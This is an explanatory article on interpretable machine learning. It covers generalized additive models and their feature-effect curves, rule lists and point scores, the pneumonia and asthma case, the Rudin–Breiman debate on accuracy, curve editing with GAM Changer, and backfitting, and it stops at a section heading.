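# Interpretable machine learning as a goal: glass-box models, feature-effect curves and the cost in accuracy

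## What makes a model interpretable, and what is a feature effect?

Interpretable machine learning deals with predictive models that people can understand. Much of the work concerns tabular data, which is laid out like a spreadsheet. Each row is a case, such as a hospital patient, and each column is a feature, such as age or blood pressure, except for one column that holds the outcome. A learning algorithm takes rows with known outcomes and produces a model, which predicts the outcome of a new row from its features. The task is called regression if the outcome is a number, such as a house price, and classification if it is a category, often yes or no.

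Analysts judge a model by its test error, which is its error on rows it was not trained on, because a model can reproduce its training rows almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. In regression, a common measure is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. For yes/no outcomes, a common measure is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

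Many classifiers calculate in log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 to about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 to about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add any number of contributions on this scale and the total will still convert to a probability between 0 and 1.

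### Glass boxes and black boxes

A glass-box model has a structure that a person can inspect and that exactly describes how the model predicts. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) describes the requirement as full observability, meaning that a person can see what the model does over the whole range of possible inputs. Black-box models, such as large neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, are too complex for this.

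Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps the formula secret. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Based on its documentation, she thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published the formula. Publication would help much less with a network that has millions of weights because of its complexity, which is the problem that glass-box methods address.

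People usually try to understand a black box through a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. LIME, for instance, fits a small linear model to the black box's predictions near one case, and SHAP divides a single prediction into amounts credited to each feature. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source package of the same name that offers "glassbox" models and, separately, "blackbox" explanation methods.

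Rudin defends the distinction by arguing that an explanation matching the black box everywhere would be the same function in readable form, so nobody would need the original. An explanation kept alongside the original must therefore differ from it somewhere, and if the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong on the other 10%. This argument is sound for explanations meant to represent the whole model. It is weaker against plots meant only to show an average tendency, which Rudin herself proposes calling summaries or trends. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more willing to use post-hoc accounts because they can carry useful information without reducing predictive performance, though he warns that they can also be plausible and misleading.

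### The families of glass-box model

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys the main forms of glass-box model for tabular data. The simplest is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight that the reader can see and adds the results.

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each depending on the last result, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Trees suit categorical data in which features combine in complicated ways. They are readable only when small, and how small they can be depends partly on the algorithm. On a standard test problem called Monk 2, Rudin and colleagues show a 16-leaf tree with 69.4% test accuracy from CART, a 1980s method that picks one split at a time and never revisits it. A newer method that optimises the whole tree at once produced a 9-leaf tree with 73.2% accuracy.

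Rule lists put the questions in a single column of "if" and "else if" statements, and the first rule that applies decides the case. Rudin gives one that an algorithm learned from arrest records from a Florida county. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the same county's data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

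Point scores are linear models with small whole-number weights, and doctors use them because they can add up the points without a computer. In a score for sleep apnea that Rudin and colleagues reproduce, a patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index is at least 40, and −6 for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she should be tested. Without hypertension, she would score 0 and screen negative.

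The two rows for body mass index already form a crude curve. Its height is 0 up to an index of 30, 2 between 30 and 40, and 4 from 40 onwards. The last family, the generalized additive model (GAM), extends this idea by letting every feature have a curve of whatever shape the data support.

### The additive model and its curves

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced the class by replacing each weighted feature of a linear model with a smooth function of that feature. In current notation the model is

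g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd)

Here y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value for a case with the given features. For a yes/no outcome coded as 1 and 0, E[y] is the probability of a yes. The case has d features, x1 to xd. Each feature has its own shape function, f1 to fd, which gives the feature's contribution at every value it can take. The intercept, b0, is a constant to which these contributions are added. The link function, g, sets the scale on which they add up. In ordinary regression g leaves E[y] unchanged, and in classification it usually converts the probability to log-odds.

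Nori and colleagues describe each shape function as a lookup table, so making a prediction takes little more than looking up each feature's contribution and adding them. In an invented model of disease risk with an intercept of −2.0, a 70-year-old patient's age contributes +0.8, blood pressure +0.3 and body mass index −0.1. Added to the intercept, these give log-odds of −1.0, or a probability of about 27%. The intercept alone would have given 12%.

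The vertical position of each curve is a convention. One could raise the age curve by 5 everywhere and lower the blood-pressure curve by 5 without changing any prediction, so Hastie and Tibshirani fix each curve to average zero. A height of zero on the age curve therefore means that age makes its average contribution, not that it carries no risk. The same step in log-odds can also change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting point. The +0.8 for age moves a patient from 12% to 23% if everything else leaves the log-odds at −2.0, but from 50% to 69% if everything else leaves them at 0.

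A feature effect here means how a model's prediction changes as one feature varies while the others stay fixed. It describes the model and need not reflect causes in the world. For most models, a feature has no single effect. A tree may split on age in three branches, with a different threshold in each, so it has no single age curve. In a GAM, age enters the sum once, through its own shape function, and its contribution is the same whatever the other features are. Plotting that function therefore shows everything the model does with age. Analysts can draw a similar-looking curve for a black box by averaging its predictions (a partial dependence plot), but that curve summarises the model and is not a component of it.

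The other additive families are special cases of the GAM. If every shape function is a straight line, the GAM is a linear model, and the slope of each line fully describes that feature's effect. If the shape functions are step functions with a few whole-number values, the GAM is a point score. The formula has stayed the same since 1986, but fitting methods have moved from smoothing routines to boosted trees and small neural networks.

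### Interactions

An additive model sums one-feature curves, so it cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Suppose the risk of some disease, in per cent, is as follows.

| | Non-smoker | Smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 1 | 3 |
| Old | 2 | 8 |

Smoking adds 2 points of risk for the young and 6 for the old. If the four groups are equally large and contributions add up directly in points of risk, averages give the additive model with the smallest total squared error. The overall average is (1 + 3 + 2 + 8)/4 = 3.5. The young average 2 and the old average 5, so age contributes −1.5 for the young and +1.5 for the old. Non-smokers average 1.5 and smokers 5.5, so smoking contributes −2 for non-smokers and +2 for smokers.

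| Group | Additive prediction | True risk | True minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young non-smoker | 3.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Young smoker | 3.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Old non-smoker | 3.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Old smoker | 3.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 7 | 8 | +1 |

The model misses every group by 1, and more data would not help. Any additive model must give smoking the same effect at both ages, while the true effects differ by 4. The squared error is smallest when that difference is split equally across the four groups. The fitted smoking effect, a rise of 4, is the average of 2 and 6. This fitted effect also depends on who is in the data, even if the risk in each group stays the same. If three quarters of the people were young and half of each age group smoked, the best additive fit would put the effect of smoking at 3.

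The apparent strength of an interaction also depends on the link function, and part of an interaction on one scale can be additive on another. If the model adds log-odds instead of points of risk, smoking contributes about 1.12 for the young and 1.45 for the old. The effect for the old is then about 1.3 times the effect for the young, compared with three times on the risk scale.

The direct fix is to add a term that depends on both features. A small table with +1, −1, −1 and +1 in the four cells would make the predictions above exact. A GAM with such two-feature terms is called a GA2M. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) tested the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used GAM built from many small boosted trees, with and without pair terms. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the pair terms cut the root mean squared error from 99.8 to 49.4. On a dataset of diabetes indicators, they raised the AUC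 only from 0.829 to 0.831. An analyst cannot tell in advance from the additive formula whether pair terms will make a large or a small difference.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Defining "interpretable" is much harder than agreeing that a curve is more readable than a neural network. Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three things they might mean by calling a model transparent.

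The strictest standard is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, illustrate it with a rule list for stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart rhythm. The list has seven statements, which its developers learned from data on 12,586 patients. The first assigns a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, and a patient who meets none of the conditions gets 8.7%. A person can easily run this model by hand. But simulatability depends on size, so Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently simulatable. A linear model with thousands of weights or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

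Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and step should have a meaning that a person can grasp, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. This rules out models built on anonymous or heavily processed inputs. A readable parameter can still mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination is easy to read but may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

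Lipton's remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. One can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a guarantee is useful, but it does not show how a fitted model's predictions depend on age.

Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. An interpretation can fail in three ways: the model may fit the data badly (low predictive accuracy), the account of the model may be unfaithful to it (low descriptive accuracy), or the result may not be useful to its audience. Simple models do well on descriptive accuracy but sometimes have lower predictive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues class GAMs as modular, meaning that a reader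 can interpret parts of the prediction independently, and rank modular models as harder to understand than sparse or simulatable ones.

A further meaning comes from practice. Experts often want to check a model against what they already know, and for this a plot is necessary but may not be enough. Koike argues that the two-feature surfaces of existing GA2Ms are so irregular that a practitioner cannot compare them with domain knowledge, even though every one of them can go on a screen. His own model allows each surface only a single smooth hill or valley. Rudin builds the same concern into her account of interpretability. She holds that no all-purpose definition is possible, and that an interpretable model is usually one whose form obeys constraints suited to its field, for example that predicted risk must never fall as a certain measurement rises. One can write the preference for simplicity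 into training by minimising

average error + C × (a penalty for complexity)

where C sets the exchange rate. If the penalty counts the rules in a list and C is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it removes at least one percentage point of training error.

Researchers are still trying to settle the definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing definitions don't explain how to design an interpretable model, and proposes one intended to do so. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes testing a model by breaking it into pieces, explaining each piece, and checking whether the explanations combine into an account of the whole. A large regression may fail this test, and a sparse neural network may pass it. Neither proposal has become a standard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*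 (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not score their interpretability, because there is no accepted measure. It did sort the methods by Lipton's three senses, placing decision trees under simulatability and both linear models and EBMs under decomposability.

Effect curves belong there because they let people read a model one part at a time. An EBM with thirty features may have thirty curves with hundreds of small steps between them, so nobody will run it in their head, even though each prediction takes only thirty lookups and a sum. But a physician can check the age curve alone against domain knowledge and ask whether risk should dip at 85. This check is only as good as the match between the curve and the people it describes. In the smoking example above, the physician would be assessing a rise of 4, which is too high for the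 young and too low for the old.

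## Why want a model whose effects can be read directly?

A study of pneumonia is a standard example of why readable effects matter. It shows that a model can predict well on test data and still be dangerous to use, and that plotting an effect can expose the problem.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds. On another, the network led by about 0.02. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression.

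A rule from another method in the comparison worried them. A rule-learning program, less accurate than the networks but readable, had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But the project was meant to predict risk before anyone had decided on treatment. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered asthmatics' death rate.

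The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or without the asthma column. They gave up on the networks because they could not tell which other patterns needed removing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that the team could see and change.

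Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and has 46 features from medical histories, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also fitted the same kinds of model to a newer and much larger dataset to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

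| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The black-box models in this comparison date from 2015. The pneumonia test set included only about 470 deaths, so another sample might have ranked the five models differently. Still, the table shows that requiring readable effects reduced accuracy little or not at all on these two tasks.

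The GA2M for pneumonia had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. Its asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as before. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which went unnoticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. If so, the team was right to fear that the network had other problems besides asthma.

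An analyst could also have found the asthma effect in the neural network by switching the asthma input on and off and watching the predicted risk fall. Repeating the test for the other features would not have taken much work, since there were only 46 in all. But in a network, the size and even the direction of the change may vary from patient to patient, so the analyst would have to decide which patients to test and how to average the results. The GA2M requires no such choices, because its plotted terms make up the whole model.

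### What editing could repair

Caruana and colleagues propose either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Both are easy because the model is a sum of terms. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one does not shift predictions up or down overall, and the other 55 stay the same. Dropping the asthma column and retraining would be less predictable, because the remaining curves can change when a correlated feature is removed, and a feature such as wheezing might pick up part of the asthma pattern. But editing the asthma term does not correct any part of the pattern that other features already capture.

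The data do not show the death rate of asthmatics who do not get intensive care, and editing the model cannot supply it. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as making an average contribution, but Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics outside hospital are at much higher risk. A doctor who redraws the term must choose its height from medical judgement or other studies.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out in another set of slides that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know who will die given the care patients actually receive, and under that care asthmatics die less often. The model goes wrong when a hospital uses it to decide what care to give. This problem cannot be detected from test error, because doctors treated the test patients the same way as the training patients. Correcting the asthma term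 might even make the model score slightly worse on the test set.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin makes a more general argument about high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail, parole and medical treatment. It starts from her point in the previous section that a post-hoc explanation must differ from the black box somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the black box. Where the two differ, the explanation can mislead. She adds that for many high-stakes decisions a readable model with similar accuracy exists, so organisations should use it and stop explaining black boxes. Most of this is reasoning about what explanations are, but the claim about similar accuracy is empirical and may hold for some tasks and not others.

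That starting point covers only explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual explanation is narrower. It states a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, for example that an applicant with $1,000 less debt would have got the loan. Because it covers so little, it can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting the changed application. Rudin replies that such statements give too little information for high-stakes use. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts outside the database, and COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting rearrest, does not include the seriousness of the current charge. The judge could see that omission in a readable score and allow for it, but a counterfactual about one defendant's age or record would not reveal it.

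Rudin's main evidence that explanations mislead also concerns COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A second model can reproduce most of a tool's scores using different features, so the second model's weights are poor evidence of which features the tool uses.

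Her other example comes from image recognition, where saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. For one picture of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical study of medical models, reports a more systematic test in which researchers compared saliency maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one with random weights. Several popular methods often produced much the same map for both.

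Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and that scientists deliberately distort their models to understand things. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other, yet students learn something true about gases from it. An explanation of a black box could likewise be useful despite distorting the model. Sullivan does not defend every method this way, since her aim is to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

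The comparison works best where people know the limits of the approximation. Chemists know that the gas law fails at high pressure, but a person who receives an explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases usually can't tell whether their own case is among the other 10%. An approximate explanation may be enough for a developer who wants to know roughly how a model behaves, but inadequate for telling a prisoner why the parole board refused release.

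### Accuracy first: Breiman's position

Rudin's conclusion would not follow if readable models predicted much worse, however bad the explanations were. The classic claim that they do comes from Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests and helped invent CART, the tree-fitting method from the previous section. His "Two Cultures" essay (Breiman, 2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman argued that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", and he advised analysts to aim for predictive accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

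His main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features for each. To measure how much each feature mattered in a random forest, he shuffled its values among held-out patients and recorded how much the error rose. A large rise meant that the feature mattered. By this measure, the most important features were 12 and 17, which were highly correlated with each other. The weights in a logistic regression pointed to features 7 and 11 instead.

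| Model | Error on held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 features | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, features 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, feature 12 only | 15.7% |
| Random forest, all 19 features | 12.3% |
| Random forest, feature 12 only | 14.3% |

Predictions from the two features that looked most important in the readable model were worse than assuming that everyone survives. Breiman concluded that a model that predicts poorly gives unreliable information about the world, however easy it is to read. This is a serious reason not to trust a feature-effect curve just because it is clear.

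The same table also supports using black boxes to help build readable models. Once the forest had identified feature 12, a logistic regression with that feature alone did better than one with all 19. The single-feature model's 15.7% error rate is probably a little too low, since Breiman chose the feature after analysing the same patients. The forest with all features still had an error rate 3.4 percentage points lower, or about five fewer errors in 155 patients. Rudin accepts using black boxes to learn how much accuracy is possible before building a readable model.

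Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies to Breiman with his own observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and many of these regressions may come within 1% of the lowest error while implying that different features matter. The Rashomon set is the set of all good models in a given class.

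Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about as well as the best one, probably contains some simple models. When outcomes are noisy, complex models do badly on new data, so analysts turn to simpler families, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well. A large Rashomon set also contains neighbourhoods of similar functions, and since simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, at least some of those neighbourhoods should include a simple function. Rudin adds that Breiman was comparing forests with straight-line models and CART trees. A GAM can let the risk of rearrest fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot.

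The argument depends on noise and on how well simple functions approximate complicated ones. Rudin excludes image recognition and language, where the input nearly determines the right answer and neural networks dominate. For noisy tabular data, the argument implies that a good readable model is likely to exist, but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset. The Rashomon effect also remains a problem for readers of glass-box models. If several GAMs are equally accurate but have different curves, readers can't use accuracy to decide which curves to believe. Rudin agrees that people should not infer causes from a single model, and prefers other methods for causal questions.

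Breiman heard a practical version of this reply in 2001, when Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, commented on Breiman's essay. Hoadley reported that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm. One company's data cannot show which of them is right, so comparisons across many datasets are needed.

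Rudin's experience suggests that readable models can help improve accuracy in a way that comparisons on a fixed dataset cannot measure. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could understand the readable models and comment on them, and their comments helped the team correct the data and reframe the problem, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did. This is the project leader's own account, and nobody repeated the project with black boxes for comparison.

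### If readable models are as good, why do people use black boxes?

Rudin argues that one reason companies prefer secret models is commercial. They can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but customers are unlikely to pay for a three-line rule list. Readable models also take more work. An analyst has to decide what readability means in the field, build meaningful features and often solve a harder optimisation problem. Many organisations employ nobody trained to do this.

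She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators should forbid a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurately readable methods perform on the same task. The weaker rule has the advantage of not assuming the disputed premise, and it would produce evidence about the accuracy gap for each task.

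Rudin also criticizes complicated tools for leaving more room for human error. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or more entries that COMPAS needs, and their mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs. This argument supports using models with few inputs more than it supports using readable ones. A GAM with 130 curves would be exposed to the same mistakes, although a reader could see how much each one had changed the score.

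### Is interpretability the right goal?

Some critics reject the terms of this debate because, as the previous section showed, "interpretable" has no agreed definition. If people want interpretability for the sake of safety, fairness or reliability, it may be better to pursue and measure those directly. For example, an auditor can compare a model's error rates for men and women without understanding how the model works.

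Grote sets out a well-developed medical version of this position before criticising it. The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already use treatments whose mechanisms nobody understands, because trials have shown that they help. He would hold predictive models to the same standard, preferably through randomised trials that measure patients' health, and would accept an opaque model that passed. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly base trust in a model on its validation, its robustness under changed conditions, its record of use and the judgement of experts.

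Grote replies that we learn less from a trial of a model than from a trial of a drug. A drug's effect in a trial often carries over to ordinary hospitals if the trial included the right kinds of patient. A model can fail in another hospital in the same city if staff there use different equipment or label their data differently. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. Other models diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many relied on text printed on the image or on the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote adds that doctors who do not know what a model relies on cannot tell when to overrule it.

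The asthma pattern partly supports this reply. Ordinary validation on held-out patients would have missed the problem, because the held-out data had the same flaw as the training data. A randomised trial of the kind London recommends might well have caught it, but only after the hospital had sent some asthmatics home. Reading the model revealed it beforehand with little effort, so reading is a useful check before a trial, though not a substitute for one. Grote agrees that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. Medical knowledge has gaps, so a doctor may be unable to say whether a strange curve is an error or a discovery.

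Grote defends interpretable models, but he doubts that very simple ones are feasible for much of clinical medicine, where many applications involve images. He thinks neural networks with some interpretable components are more promising. Simpler models are an option for tabular data such as the pneumonia records.

### What people do with readable effects

One everyday use of such a model is finding errors in data. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model showed high risk at very low and very high rates and nothing informative in between. Caruana and colleagues investigated this odd shape and found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The people who compiled the data had entered normal or unmeasured rates as 0, which accounted for 91% of patients. The model would have given an arbitrary answer to a hospital that entered a true rate of 80. The age curve also had small jumps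 at 67 and 86. In his slides, Caruana advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human decisions or policies. Retirement might explain the jump at 67, but the one at 86 could equally be an artefact of the fit.

Analysts can also edit the curves they read. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that displays each curve of a GAM and lets users select a stretch to flatten, straighten, remove the effect of, or change so that it never falls or never rises. To stop a stretch from falling, the program finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that many patients share. If four neighbouring steps with equal numbers of patients have heights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the result is 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The program recalculates accuracy after each edit, for everyone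 and for chosen subgroups, and keeps a history so that users can undo any change.

A physician on the team used it on a model trained with records of 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of 96°F and was lower at 95°F. There is no physiological reason for this, so the physician removed the peak. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, and the physician flattened the dip. The physician decided against replacing the breathing-rate curve with a straight line, the simplest correction, because that would have erased a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who do not have sepsis. In 2022 a large hospital was planning to adapt the edited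 model for its own use.

Some of these edits reflect values as well as knowledge. The physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, although many such readings are probably measurement errors, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that the opposite preference would apply in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Editing the curves also cannot change the fact that the model learned partly from doctors' habits, because the outcome in these records was whether a child had received treatment for sepsis.

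The team also edited a GAM trained on the 1990s pneumonia data. Its predicted risk fell sharply after the age of 100, and they changed it to stay level. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 people and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. Most of those affected were women, because women live longer. An analyst who watched only overall accuracy would have seen almost no change, whatever the edit did to those 28 people.

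Readable effects also give exact reasons for individual predictions, which can help lenders who must explain refusals to applicants. In Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, one patient had a predicted 93% chance of returning within 30 days. The four largest contributions came from the patient's inpatient visits: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. Together they added about 1.1 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. A short list like this is accurate but incomplete when the model is very large. This one has 4,456 terms, and the four largest account for less than a quarter of the difference between this patient and the average one.

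Some researchers therefore restrict the curves so that each reason is easy to state. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) build a classification GAM from thresholds, with at most one low and one high cut-off for each numerical feature. On records of patients with a chronic liver disease, one of its rules is a platelet count of 137,000 per microlitre or less. Of the 41 patients who met it, 68% had the most advanced stage of the disease, compared with 35% overall. A doctor can repeat such a rule to a patient, though Zhao and Welsch warn that the cut-offs are not diagnostic thresholds.

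The duty to give reasons can also influence the model itself. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists who used GAMs at work to try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. The model gave slightly lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one to make the curve run in a single direction and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another left the pattern in place, and another wanted to consult finance experts first. The two who raised the scores both worked in finance and had needed to remove counterintuitive patterns from models at work because lenders must explain their decisions. One of them worried that a careless user could add any relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the program's safeguards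 cannot prevent this, and call for more work on auditing edits.

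## How is a glass-box additive model fitted?

The curves that analysts read and edit can depend on the fitting algorithm as well as the data. Fitting is difficult mainly because features vary together. If patients with high blood pressure tend to be older, a plot of the outcome against age alone will include part of the effect of blood pressure. Fitting methods deal with this by working on residuals, the differences between the actual outcomes and the model's current predictions.

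The following four invented patients are few enough to fit by hand.

| Patient | Age | Blood pressure | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | normal | 1 |
| B | 50 | high | 6 |
| C | 60 | normal | 5 |
| D | 70 | high | 12 |

### Backfitting

Hastie and Tibshirani fitted their models by backfitting, a procedure that Friedman and Stuetzle had published in 1981. Suppose an analyst already knew every curve except the one for age. Subtracting the intercept and the other curves from each patient's outcome would leave a partial residual, and the average partial residual at each age would be the age curve. In practice nobody knows the other curves, so backfitting starts with a poor guess and improves it:

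1. Set the intercept to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick a feature, and subtract the intercept and all the other features' current curves from each outcome.
3. Smooth the resulting partial residuals against the chosen feature to get its new curve.
4. Shift the new curve up or down so that it averages zero over the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature, always using the latest version of the other curves.
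6. Go through all the features again, and stop when a full pass no longer reduces the squared error.

Smoothing means replacing scattered points with a curve that follows their local average. Hastie and Tibshirani mostly used running lines, which fit a short straight line to the points nearest each value. Four patients are too few for that, so here the smoother for age is a single straight line and the smoother for blood pressure is each group's average.

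The average stay is 6 days. In the first pass, the age line rises by 0.32 days per year, and the partial residuals for blood pressure average +1.4 days for high and −1.4 for normal. In the second pass, the age slope falls to 0.264 and the blood-pressure effects grow to ±1.68. The values eventually settle at 0.25 and ±1.75. The first slope was too steep because patients with high blood pressure are ten years older on average, so the age line included part of the effect of blood pressure.

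Hastie and Tibshirani point out that backfitting reaches the ordinary least-squares solution when every smoother is a straight-line fit. The theory for other smoothers was weaker, and the convergence proof they cite covers only a class they call impractical. They also warn that the individual curves may not be unique even when the best additive prediction is. If two columns are identical, any division of the effect between their curves gives the same predictions. Backfitting with straight lines would give the whole effect to whichever column came first.

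Smoothing a single feature at a time made models easier to read, and it also avoided a shortage of nearby data. A smoother relies on nearby cases, which become scarce as the number of features grows. If data are spread evenly over one feature, a tenth of the cases lie within a tenth of its range. If they are spread evenly over ten features, a box holding a tenth of the cases must cover about 79% of the range of each, so an average over the box is hardly local.

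The analyst must also decide how many neighbours to use. With too few, the curve follows individual patients too closely, and with too many it flattens real bends. Hastie and Tibshirani used cross-validation, predicting each case from the others and looking for the number of neighbours that gave the smallest error. They then preferred a smoother curve if it raised that error by less than 1%.

Yes/no outcomes need an extra step, because an outcome of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and cannot be smoothed on that scale. Hastie and Tibshirani's solution, local scoring, replaces each outcome y with a working value:

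z = η + (y − p) / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the model's current probability for the case and η is the same prediction in log-odds. If p is 0.2, η is about −1.39, and the working value z is about 3.61 if the event happened and −2.64 if it did not. The algorithm runs backfitting on the working values, giving each case a weight of p(1 − p), then recalculates p and repeats. On records of 306 women who had surgery for breast cancer, letting three features follow curves instead of straight lines reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 328.75 to 308.22. The curves added about as much flexibility as four extra parameters would.

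### Smoothness as a penalty

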